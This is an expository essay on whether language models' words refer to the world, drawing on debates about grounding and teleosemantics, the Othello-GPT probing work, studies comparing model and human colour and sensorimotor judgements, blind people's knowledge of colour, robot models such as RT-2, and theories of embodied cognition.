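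A language model can meet the information condition indirectly. People who had seen fires wrote about them, and their sentences carry traces of what fires are like. Even word order can carry such traces. In Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", the verbs follow the order of events. People also rely on information from others. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in this chain of people passing on information. In their 2026 summary, they concede that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends *completely* on other people.

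### Training for accurate answers

The selection condition is harder to meet. During pretraining, a model succeeds if it predicts the next token, whatever the facts may be. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on the later training with human ratings. They describe a simplified version in which accuracy is all that counts:

1. Judges pick the more accurate of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it.
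2. This strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers. These states help because they carry information about the facts.
3. Carrying that information is therefore their function.

Suppose one answer to a question about the capital of Australia says Sydney and another says Canberra. Both are good English, but which one succeeds depends on which city is the capital, so the standard for success lies outside the text.

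On this view, a language model doesn't have to be reliable for its words to refer to things, so its false statements are no evidence that its words are meaningless. If it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness theorems," the sentence is wrong about Peano, which is possible only if "Peano" refers to him.

Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if a fairly minor stage of training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since models are impressive before that stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about anything. Simple animals have states that refer to things in their surroundings, and a complicated system might not. This reply is consistent but has a strange consequence. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained model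 exactly. It would answer every question just as the trained model does, but on their account its words would refer to nothing because it has no history. So reference in this sense can't explain a model's good answers at the moment it gives them.

### A model trained on board-game moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself for a model to refer to the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model with limited capacity may predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences about it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

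In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The lists of moves give the squares the players chose but not the discs' colours.

The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Suppose Black plays d3. This traps the disc on d4, which turns black, and White may now play c3, c5 or e3. If the disc on d4 had stayed white, White could play c5, e3, d2, d6 or f4, but not c3. So anyone predicting White's options has to account for a change that the text doesn't mention. A model could memorise the answer for the first move, but the number of possible games soon becomes much too large for that.

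*Large language models learn to represent the world* reports that the model almost always chose legal moves. The researchers then trained "probes", small programs that successfully predicted what was on each square from the activity inside the network. Later work found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

Finally, the researchers changed the activity inside the network so that it represented a different disc on a square. In the example above, changing d4 from "yours" to "mine" should make the model stop predicting c3 and start predicting d2, d6 and f4. Changes of this kind did shift the model's predictions to fit the altered board. A probe alone might find information that the network never uses, just as a tree's rings record its age without the tree using that record. The shift in predictions shows that the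 network does use the information about the board. Training presumably kept these states because they helped the model predict moves.

The example is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce states that track something the text never describes. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from the list of moves. A conversation about coconuts doesn't similarly determine where the coconuts are or what they look like. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most text doesn't follow such strict rules, and they limit this argument to narrow domains.

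### Why a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If accuracy training can meet both conditions, a system doesn't need a body to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that having a body isn't enough for reference. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps that the robot can carry out. The developers didn't train the model on whether the robot succeeded, so none of the model's internal states persisted because they helped the robot succeed. The model's words may refer to things because of its earlier training, but connecting it to a robot doesn't help them do so.

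Other robots use a single model, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. Some of the model's internal states persist because they help the robot grasp the right object. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the most interesting robots are now of this kind, and mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. They think a body contributes to reference when training depends on what the body does.

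They are more doubtful about CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, because its training rewards only correct matches, not any other success in the world. This seems inconsistent with their treatment of Othello-GPT. Keeping track of whether a photograph shows a dog usually helps CLIP match it with a caption about a dog, just as keeping track of the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves. If the indirect argument works for Othello-GPT, it should probably work for CLIP too. That wouldn't affect their claim about bodies, because CLIP doesn't have a body.

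### Direct and indirect grounding

Harnad's dictionary argument implies that some words need a direct connection with things, even if all the others get their meaning from definitions. In *Vector Grounding?* he gives the example of a blind person, who can learn a lot about colour from people who see, but only because the words in their explanations already connect with things the blind person has felt, heard or done. In a later post, Harnad adds that language models can't ground words even indirectly, because indirect grounding builds on words the learner has already grounded directly, and language models have none.

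This is a fair objection to the examples of Peano and uranium. Luke has never met Peano, but he has met people, read books and done sums. The example shows that a speaker can use one word to refer to something without having had direct contact with it. It doesn't follow that a speaker could do this for every word at once.

Even if a language can't get all its meanings from other words, a single speaker might still get all of theirs from other people, as long as some of those people have connected words to things directly. A model's word "apple" traces back to people who have held apples, so the explanation of its meaning isn't circular. Harnad therefore needs a further reason why the speaker has to be one of those people. His reason is that the word must mean something to the speaker, which he thinks requires an ability to recognise apples and do things with them. If that is the test, a text-only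 model fails it for apples, whatever else is true of its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether the model's internal states are *about* apples, and training history could well be relevant to that.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them. A person using a language model writes a prompt, receives some output and interprets that. For a person in situation h, the model's answer is sound if

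P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the user takes from the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Suppose reliable texts support the claims that Peano was Italian and that he proposed axioms for arithmetic. A model that says he proposed the axioms gives a sound answer. If it adds that he proved incompleteness, the answer is no longer sound, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. When a prompt is ambiguous, the only safe answer consists of claims that hold on every reading of it.

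Floridi and colleagues' diagram includes an arrow for experience, which leads from people directly to the world. The model has no such arrow, and everything it gets right comes from content that people have already grounded. The diagram describes well how a model depends on human writing, but it can't show that the model's output has no meaning of its own, because they assume from the start that the user does all the interpreting. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the diagram and add that the model's internal states refer to things through the human texts. The two groups would then disagree only about whether reference that depends on people counts as the model's own.

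Harnad thinks Floridi and colleagues are too generous to models, and he calls what models do cheating. He adds that an arrow representing experience is a poor substitute for being able to act on things.

### Whether training on human judgements is enough

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects a language model's internal states and that a causal chain leads from fires, through texts about fire, to the model. But he argues that neither fact gives the model what teleosemantics describes in animals.

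He compares the model with a frog. A detector in the frog's visual system fires when a fly crosses its view and stops when the fly is gone. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's state for "fire", but no fire controls that state as the fly controls the detector. Cojocariu imagines people who settle on Mars and bring along a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "heavy" and "outside" differently, because gravity there is only 38% of Earth's and going outside without protection is deadly. The model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until its developers train it on texts the settlers have written.

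This makes the information condition too strict. We can still think about Aristotle, though he no longer controls anything in our heads. Cojocariu could reply that some of our other thoughts do respond directly to the world, but that repeats Harnad's demand for some direct grounding. The Mars example doesn't show a failure of reference either. Advice to step outside is dangerous on Mars because "outside" refers to what is outside. Developers wouldn't need to retrain a current model, since a settler could tell it where it was, but a person would feel the effects of the new gravity immediately, without being told.

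Cojocariu's objection to the selection condition is stronger. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so which detectors survive depends on whether they find actual flies. A language model that makes a mistake gets a lower score from a person who has read the answer. Training therefore selects for text that satisfies people who know about the world, and the model is connected to the world through them.

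Suppose judges rate answers to 100 questions and hold false beliefs about 10 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win their approval 90 times, while one that always said what the judges believed would win it 100 times, so training would favour the second model. One could then say that its internal states have the function of tracking what judges believe, and that they track the facts only where the judges are right. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss general worries about exactly what a state represents, because they see theories of representation as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. But here, saying that the states track beliefs and saying that they track facts lead to different predictions for 10 of the answers, so the difference matters even for a theory meant only to explain behaviour.

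The objection isn't decisive, because people also learn from other people's judgements. A pupil who misuses the word "uranium" learns of the mistake from a teacher, not from handling uranium. Some training also needs no human judge. When developers reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, the score depends on what the program does when it runs. That gives us a more direct reason to think the model's internal states refer to programs than to think they refer to coconuts.

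Cojocariu also compares language models to pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape, as cameras are designed to do, but he says nobody would claim that the photograph refers to the cat. He thinks a language model has even less claim to refer, because it is like a computer-generated picture of a cat that never existed. But the photograph doesn't meet the information condition, because a camera doesn't use its pictures to decide what to do, whereas Othello-GPT does use its internal board that way.

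Cojocariu thinks grounding comes from an organism's felt encounters with things it cares about. A child knows cats before learning the word "cat", and the word then attaches to that experience. He concludes that no test conducted in language could tell a grounded speaker from a sufficiently skilled ungrounded one. If grounding requires experience, a system without experience has no grounding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière did not try to show that language models have experiences.

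### Reference without understanding

Commenters on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary raised a simpler objection. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Another, Wojciech Kryszak, mentioned controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature. People also tune these devices until their internal states guide successful behaviour, so why would a language model's states mean more?

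This is a weak objection to the claim that language models can refer. A bare correlation meets neither condition in full, and the selection condition is meant to rule out mere correlations. A well-tuned controller might meet both conditions, in which case its internal state would represent the temperature and sometimes misrepresent it. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that very simple devices can refer in this sense. Finding it absurd is a reason to reject teleosemantics in general, not only for language models.

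The complaint is right about understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not arguing that language models understand anything, know what their words mean or have minds. Neurons that detect edges also represent something, but no one supposes that they know what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks what their result achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's statement about uranium can be true or false whether or not anyone reads it, and the octopus argument fails as a proof that words learned from text alone can't be about things.

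## What text teaches about the physical world and what it leaves out

Even if a language model's word "orange" refers to oranges, the model may not know much about them. A reader can learn that an orange is a fruit and grows on trees. People also write often about its colour, though a reader who had never seen anything might not understand what they meant. Hardly anyone writes down how hard to press with a thumbnail to start peeling one. Researchers have tested models on all three kinds of knowledge, and the models generally do worse on the kinds that people put into words less.

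### Colour

Colour suits this kind of test because scientists have mapped it in detail. The CIELAB system describes every colour with three numbers, for its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours on this map roughly matches how different they look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the map with the vectors of colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models trained only on text.

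The team chose 18 common colour words and placed each on the map using a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They then put the words into plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the vector that each model computed for the colour word. If the vectors reflect how colours look, words that are close on the map should also be close in the model. The team measured this with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

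τ = (comparisons on which the two orderings agree − comparisons on which they disagree) ÷ all comparisons

BERT's best score with these sentences was 0.24. This means that its vectors matched the map about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike, compared with 50% for guessing.

The correlation is modest, but it isn't due to chance, since it disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. Violet's closest neighbours include purple, lavender and pink both on the map and in BERT, although the order within such groups didn't consistently match. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, so a model apparently doesn't need to be very sophisticated to learn this much from ordinary text. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

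In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for colours and 0.92 for musical pitch, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations were lower for consonants (0.57), tastes (0.54) and the sounds of different instruments (0.42), though people don't agree much about consonants either. Notes an octave apart sound especially alike to Western listeners, and the models' ratings showed the same pattern. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. Books on music discuss both at length, so the model may have learned what listeners have written about hearing.

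In the colour test, the researchers described each colour with a web code such as #FF0000, which specifies how much red, green and blue light to mix. A model might do the test by arithmetic on these codes. But arithmetic can't explain everything, because GPT-4 grouped the same codes differently in different languages. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Asked in Russian, GPT-4 most often chose "light blue" for 33 of the 330 colour samples and "dark blue" for 18, while Russian speakers most often chose them for 26 and 29 respectively.

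Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, devised a harder test. It works like matching two maps of the same 93 towns with all the names removed. A program lays one map over the other so that the distances between towns fit as well as possible, and someone then checks how many towns are matched correctly. The researchers used 93 colours in place of towns and, in place of distances, ratings of how different each pair looked to 426 people with typical colour vision. They compared these people with two GPT models, two simple formulas and 257 people with red-green colour blindness.

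| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Distances between red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Guessing would match one colour on average. The correlations are all fairly close, but GPT-4 did much better than both formulas on the matching test, so it was doing more than either kind of arithmetic. The program matched the colours without any labelled examples. For colours, at least, two patterns of similarity can be enough to work out which item in one corresponds to which in the other.

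However, GPT-4 had probably trained on images as well as text. GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text, matched 11 colours, well above chance but far below human performance. Marjieh and colleagues give a reason to think images weren't the main cause of GPT-4's success. Photographs don't help anyone learn about pitch, yet GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour.

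Matching typical viewers' colour ratings doesn't show that a system sees colour. Colour-blind people see many colours, yet their ratings matched typical viewers' far less well than GPT-4's did. In a looser task, however, Stanford (2025) reports that colour-blind people and people with typical vision shared more colour associations with each other than with GPT-3.5. The older model may explain part of that gap, since *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found strong correlations between GPT-4's associations and people's. But *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) describes an earlier finding that agreement between models and people falls as descriptions of colours become more complex and subjective.

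### Smelling, tasting and kicking

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied much more than colour. They used two surveys in which thousands of people had rated English words, about 4,442 of which appear in both. Seven "non-sensorimotor" scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how big the thing it names is. On six sensory scales, people rated how much they experience something through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. On five motor scales, they rated how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head.

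The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, but asked how much *human beings* experience each thing in these ways. They made this change because ChatGPT kept replying to the original wording that it had no biological body.

People also disagree about such ratings, so the team checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's did. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

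| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor scales (7) | Sensory scales (6) | Motor scales (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This test is easier than it sounds. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.36 because each person's ratings mix a shared view with personal quirks. A perfect record of the shared view would then correlate at 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with each person's ratings. A model that correlates at only 0.6 with the shared view would correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with an individual and pass. This may explain why GPT-4's ratings for sight, touch and hand movements correlated more strongly with individuals' ratings than those ratings did with one another. It also makes it more striking that the other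 three models failed all 33 of their sensory and motor comparisons.

The drop varied by model. The team also compared words using all the scales of one kind together, to see, for example, whether pasta came out closer to noodles than to roses. By this measure, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on non-sensorimotor scales, but much worse on movement. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

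Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is so hard to learn from text. People may describe movements less often, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which need very different remedies. If people don't write about movement enough, better descriptions or recordings might fix the problem.

### Whether images help

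GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that the newer models improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The newer models also improved on touch, perhaps because photographs often show whether something is rough or soft.

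Images are probably not the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 also closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap on taste, and people's ratings for taste barely correlate with their ratings for sight. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's sensory ratings were closer to people's than those of its successor GPT-4o, which also takes images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models trained on images did no better than comparable text-only models at recognising sensory contrasts. The text-only BERT scored highest, with 72% correct. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training for anyone to separate their effects.

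The four models that Xu, Peng and colleagues compared are now old, and they collected the GPT ratings in mid-2023. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ratings may also understate what models have learned. The study started with GPT-4o mini, whose ratings for sight had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08). After the researchers trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, the correlation between its ratings of other words and people's rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor scales.

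Much of the relevant information must already have been in the model, because it can't have learned from those ratings how thousands of other things feel. It had not been using that information to answer this kind of question. Training on English ratings also improved the model's ratings of Dutch words, and training only on Dutch ratings for the senses even improved its English ratings for movement.

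Wu and colleagues conclude that training can steer a model towards more embodied, grounded representations, but the model may partly have learned how people use a rating scale. When they trained another copy on questions and answers about sensory knowledge, its ratings were no better than the original model's on five of the eleven scales. If training had given the model a general grasp of what things feel like, the form of the questions should have mattered less. Taste also remained difficult, with the score rising only from 0.36 to 0.56. People give most words a taste rating close to zero, which leaves a model little to learn from.

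### Concepts from prediction alone

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers gave models a description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and asked for the word, in this case "moon". With 24 examples in its prompt, the text-trained model LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time.

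The researchers then tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a meaningless label and asking about the same description again. When the prompt contained only that pair, the model repeated the label. As they added correct pairs for other things, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The model seemed to use the other pairs to infer what kind of answer was wanted, which a table of stored answers would not do.

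They also used the model's internal states to predict how people judge similarity. For pairs of words, the predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Guessing would match 33% of their choices. The model's states predicted 52%, only slightly more than the 50% predicted by an older set of vectors that had a separate vector for each sense of a word.

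Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that humanlike concepts can arise from predicting language, without contact with the world. This conclusion is more consistent with Xu, Peng and colleagues' findings than the two papers' titles suggest. To put pasta next to noodles, a model needs information about what kind of thing each one is, which is plentiful in text, but not about how much of our experience of pasta comes through the mouth. A system could therefore arrange concepts broadly as humans do and still be wrong about many of their sensory and motor details.

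### What people born blind know

People born blind know that red is more like orange than like blue, and even blind children understand that only eyes can detect colour. This suggests that language can teach more about colour than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture but only 0.35 for colour. For example, sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, while blind people formed no such colour groups.

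The researchers think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Knowing that a robin is a bird is enough to work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it has a red breast. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering what others told them, they should have known most about colour, which sighted people found by far the easiest of the three to put into words.

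People can also infer facts about colour when there is a reason behind them. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) studied what blind people understand about colour beyond isolated facts. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understand as well as sighted people do that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Yet in one experiment, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow.

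Language models tend to have the opposite strengths. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, arbitrary facts that few people ever mention. The researchers asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Half of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half don't, such as an instruction manual.

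Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave the first kind of object more colours. Blind people's estimates correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, and GPT-4's correlated with each group's at 0.50. But on how much more colourful one object in a pair was than the other, GPT-4's estimates correlated with blind people's (0.60) and not significantly with sighted people's (0.23). That makes sense if sighted people rely partly on memories of actual books and manuals. Sighted participants often said they did, while blind participants talked about what the colours were for, such as catching a child's attention.

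GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one in any ordinary sense. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, since a model can copy the way people explain themselves. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about an object's purpose or relies on its enormous memory for text. They also describe it as trained only on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues say the available information suggests it was trained on both text and images. If so, its answers don't show what text alone can teach.

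A model trained only on text would differ greatly from a blind person, who has held bananas, heard birds and moved around furniture. Touch and hearing can teach someone a lot about shape and size, which may be one reason blind and sighted people agree so well about the shapes of animals. Colour is a fairer comparison because nobody can feel or hear it. But even there, as Harnad pointed out, a blind person can relate what people say about yellow to things they have felt or heard. Like Helen Keller's education, the studies don't show what anyone could learn without any senses.

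Models are also trained on far more text than a person could read. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. No blind person learns about colour from that much text, which helps explain why models know more stray facts. But blind people do seem to use the patterns of language more than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* found that blind people recognised words faster when text contained many other words with similar patterns of use.

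Sight still adds to what people learn about colour from language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites brain-scan evidence that both groups have knowledge of colour derived from language, and that sighted people also have sensory knowledge of it. A language model can have at most the knowledge derived from language.

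### Moravec's paradox

A person can know that kicking involves the foot and still be bad at football. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers perform adult skills such as playing draughts and taking intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The contrast is greater now that AI agents solve open problems in mathematics while general-purpose robots still lag behind software.

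Moravec's explanation was evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, while people began to reason abstractly only recently. We see and move without effort, so we don't notice how complicated these skills are. Picking up an egg takes far more computation than multiplying two large numbers, even though the multiplication feels harder.

This explains why programmers struggled to write rules for seeing and moving, since they couldn't observe how they did it themselves. It explains less well what is hard for learning systems, because nobody has to write rules for them. The available data matter more for these systems. Recognising objects in photographs was once a hard problem, but became much easier once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. People publish proofs and programs in full, but a recipe that says to knead dough until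 it is smooth leaves out how hard to push. If missing data are the main problem, the difficulty of movement isn't evidence that learning it requires a body.

Spatial reasoning is an intermediate case, because people describe some of it in words. Text-only models can learn to use directions such as "left" and "right" in simple navigation problems, according to research that *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) summarises. Models that also take images have had more trouble than one might expect. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested whether such models pick up physical details that a sentence implies but doesn't state, such as the different shapes of an egg in a frying pan and an egg in its shell. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to size, orientation or volume.

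*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* notes that leading models in 2024 did surprisingly badly even at judging whether two circles overlap. In *Thinking in Space*, from the same year, Yang and colleagues tested models with questions about distances, directions and routes in videos of rooms. People got 79% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 45%. The gap was smallest for estimates of size and distance in actual units. A model can answer some of those by knowing how long a sofa usually is, but it can't use that to work out whether the sofa is to the left of the door. These models are two years old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

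### From language models to robots

Robots offer a more direct way to find out what a system has learned without a body, because engineers can give it one and see what is still missing. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows how this works:

1. The developers start with a model that has already trained on text and images from the web.
2. People steer robots by remote control through many tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instructions and the movements.
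3. A program turns each movement into a short string of numbers, which specify how far the robot's hand should move and turn and how far its gripper should open.
4. The developers train the model to predict these numbers from the image and the instruction, much as it learned to predict words.
5. When the robot is running, a program turns the model's numbers back into movements, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

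RT-2 learned from demonstrations that the developers had used for an earlier model, RT-1. Collecting them had taken 17 months with 13 robots. In situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. When told to pick up the extinct animal from among some toys, RT-2 used what it had learned about extinction from the web to guide a mechanical arm to the dinosaur.

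RT-2 was also a much larger model, which may explain some of the improvement. But size alone can't explain it, because a large model that the developers trained only on the robot data did very poorly. The developers also found that pretraining on the web helped the robot apply movements it had been shown to new objects and instructions, but didn't teach it any new movements.

Xu, Peng and colleagues found much the same division in the ratings. Text and images teach a model what things are and what people use them for, but leave out most of what an arm has to do. The people who wrote the text and took the photographs had bodies, but the model acquired this knowledge without one.

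Newer robot models follow the same general plan. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that developers train Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series on images, language, recorded movements, descriptions of tasks and readings of the robot's own position. The first π model, from 2024, used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. A child awake 12 hours a day would accumulate that much experience in a little over two years. That is far less than 20,000 years of reading, but a person had to operate a robot for every hour of it, whereas most of the text already existed.

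Once a model has this general training, it can learn a new task with much less training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini Robotics could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. A person may need only one, so robots still seem to learn movements much less efficiently than we do, even when they have a great deal of knowledge from the web.

A system may not need a body to learn about movement, because recordings can supply some of what text leaves out. In the procedure described above, the model doesn't move anything while it learns. It studies recordings of robots that people were steering, just as a language model studies sentences that people wrote. Practice does seem to add something, though. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence also began training a model on its robots' own attempts, including their mistakes, and reported that this more than doubled how much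 work the robots got through on some of the hardest tasks.

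## Whether thinking itself depends on a body

Strong versions of embodied cognition theory hold that all thinking consists partly in bodily processes. If they are right, a system without a body could not think about anything, even prime numbers. This claim goes much further than the undisputed point that a robot needs its arms to get better at folding laundry through practice.

Embodied theorists hold that the body takes part in thinking itself. This differs from Harnad's claim about meaning, which was that a system needs senses to connect its words with things. Someone could agree with Harnad and still regard thinking as a calculation that goes on in the head once words are connected to things. If the embodied theorists are right, showing that a language model's words refer to coconuts would not show that it has any thoughts about them.

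### Five theories

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), an attack on early AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that good judgement rests on practical know-how that nobody can write down as facts and rules. Before applying a rule, a person has to see that it covers the case at hand. If they needed a second rule for that, they would need a third to know when to use the second. At some point they simply see what matters, and Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies and are used to dealing with things. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026), a Harvard student who has operated on the brains of mice hundreds of times calls the surgery "more of an art than a science".

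Dreyfus's argument works well against programs made of explicit rules, which most AI researchers were writing in 1972, but less well against neural networks, which learn from examples. Chalmers accepts that a text-only model lacks embodied know-how, but he doubts that the gap is very wide, citing findings that researchers can adapt such a model to control a body with only brief further training. Dreyfus could still be right that some know-how comes only from having a body. That is plausible for surgery, but less so for knowing when to abandon a research idea, which people mostly learn at a desk.

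Brooks reached his view by building robots, some of which walked like insects. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that intelligence needs only perception and action. On Ma and Narayanan's reading, he regarded internal models of the world as mere optimisations. One layer of control kept a robot from hitting things while another made it wander, and both ran at once without a central plan. Such a robot can avoid a wall without a stored map because it can detect the wall. Brooks expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple once a machine could get around in the world. AI has developed in almost the opposite order, as one would expect from Moravec's paradox. Brooks may still be right about how animals evolved, but perception and movement evidently don't have to come first in a machine.

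In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that cognition is the activity by which an organism makes some things in its surroundings matter to it, rather than the copying of a world that is already there. Sugar, for example, is food only because there are organisms, such as bacteria, that can live on it. Under this view, called enactivism, a chatbot doesn't think because it isn't alive. Putting a language model in control of a robot would not be enough to make it think, because the robot isn't alive either.

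Supporters of embodiment often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten in each pair could walk around, while the other rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things. *The experiential basis of concepts* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that the active kittens later moved normally, while the passive ones stumbled and bumped into things. This is good evidence that animals learn to find their way by sight partly through moving. It is much weaker evidence that thinking depends on a body, because the experiment didn't measure thinking and the passive kittens had bodies too.

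The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build many abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor. People say, for example, that a deadline is approaching or that they have put the past behind them. Lakoff and Johnson argued that people also *reason* about time this way, borrowing the structure of movement through space. Fuchs defends a recent version of this view and holds that bodily processes are part of concepts themselves. He argues that a child learns what a table is by sitting at one, because a picture doesn't convey what tables are for. But he concedes that metaphor can't fully explain abstract concepts and adds that people also work out meanings together in social life.

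A concept can originate in bodily experience without requiring a body to understand it. Fuchs points out that *lesen*, the German word for "read", comes from a word for picking things up, but someone can read a German newspaper without thinking about picking anything up. Bodily metaphors are also common in the text that language models learn from. A model could learn that an approaching deadline will soon arrive, and that a distant one leaves more time, without ever having walked anywhere.

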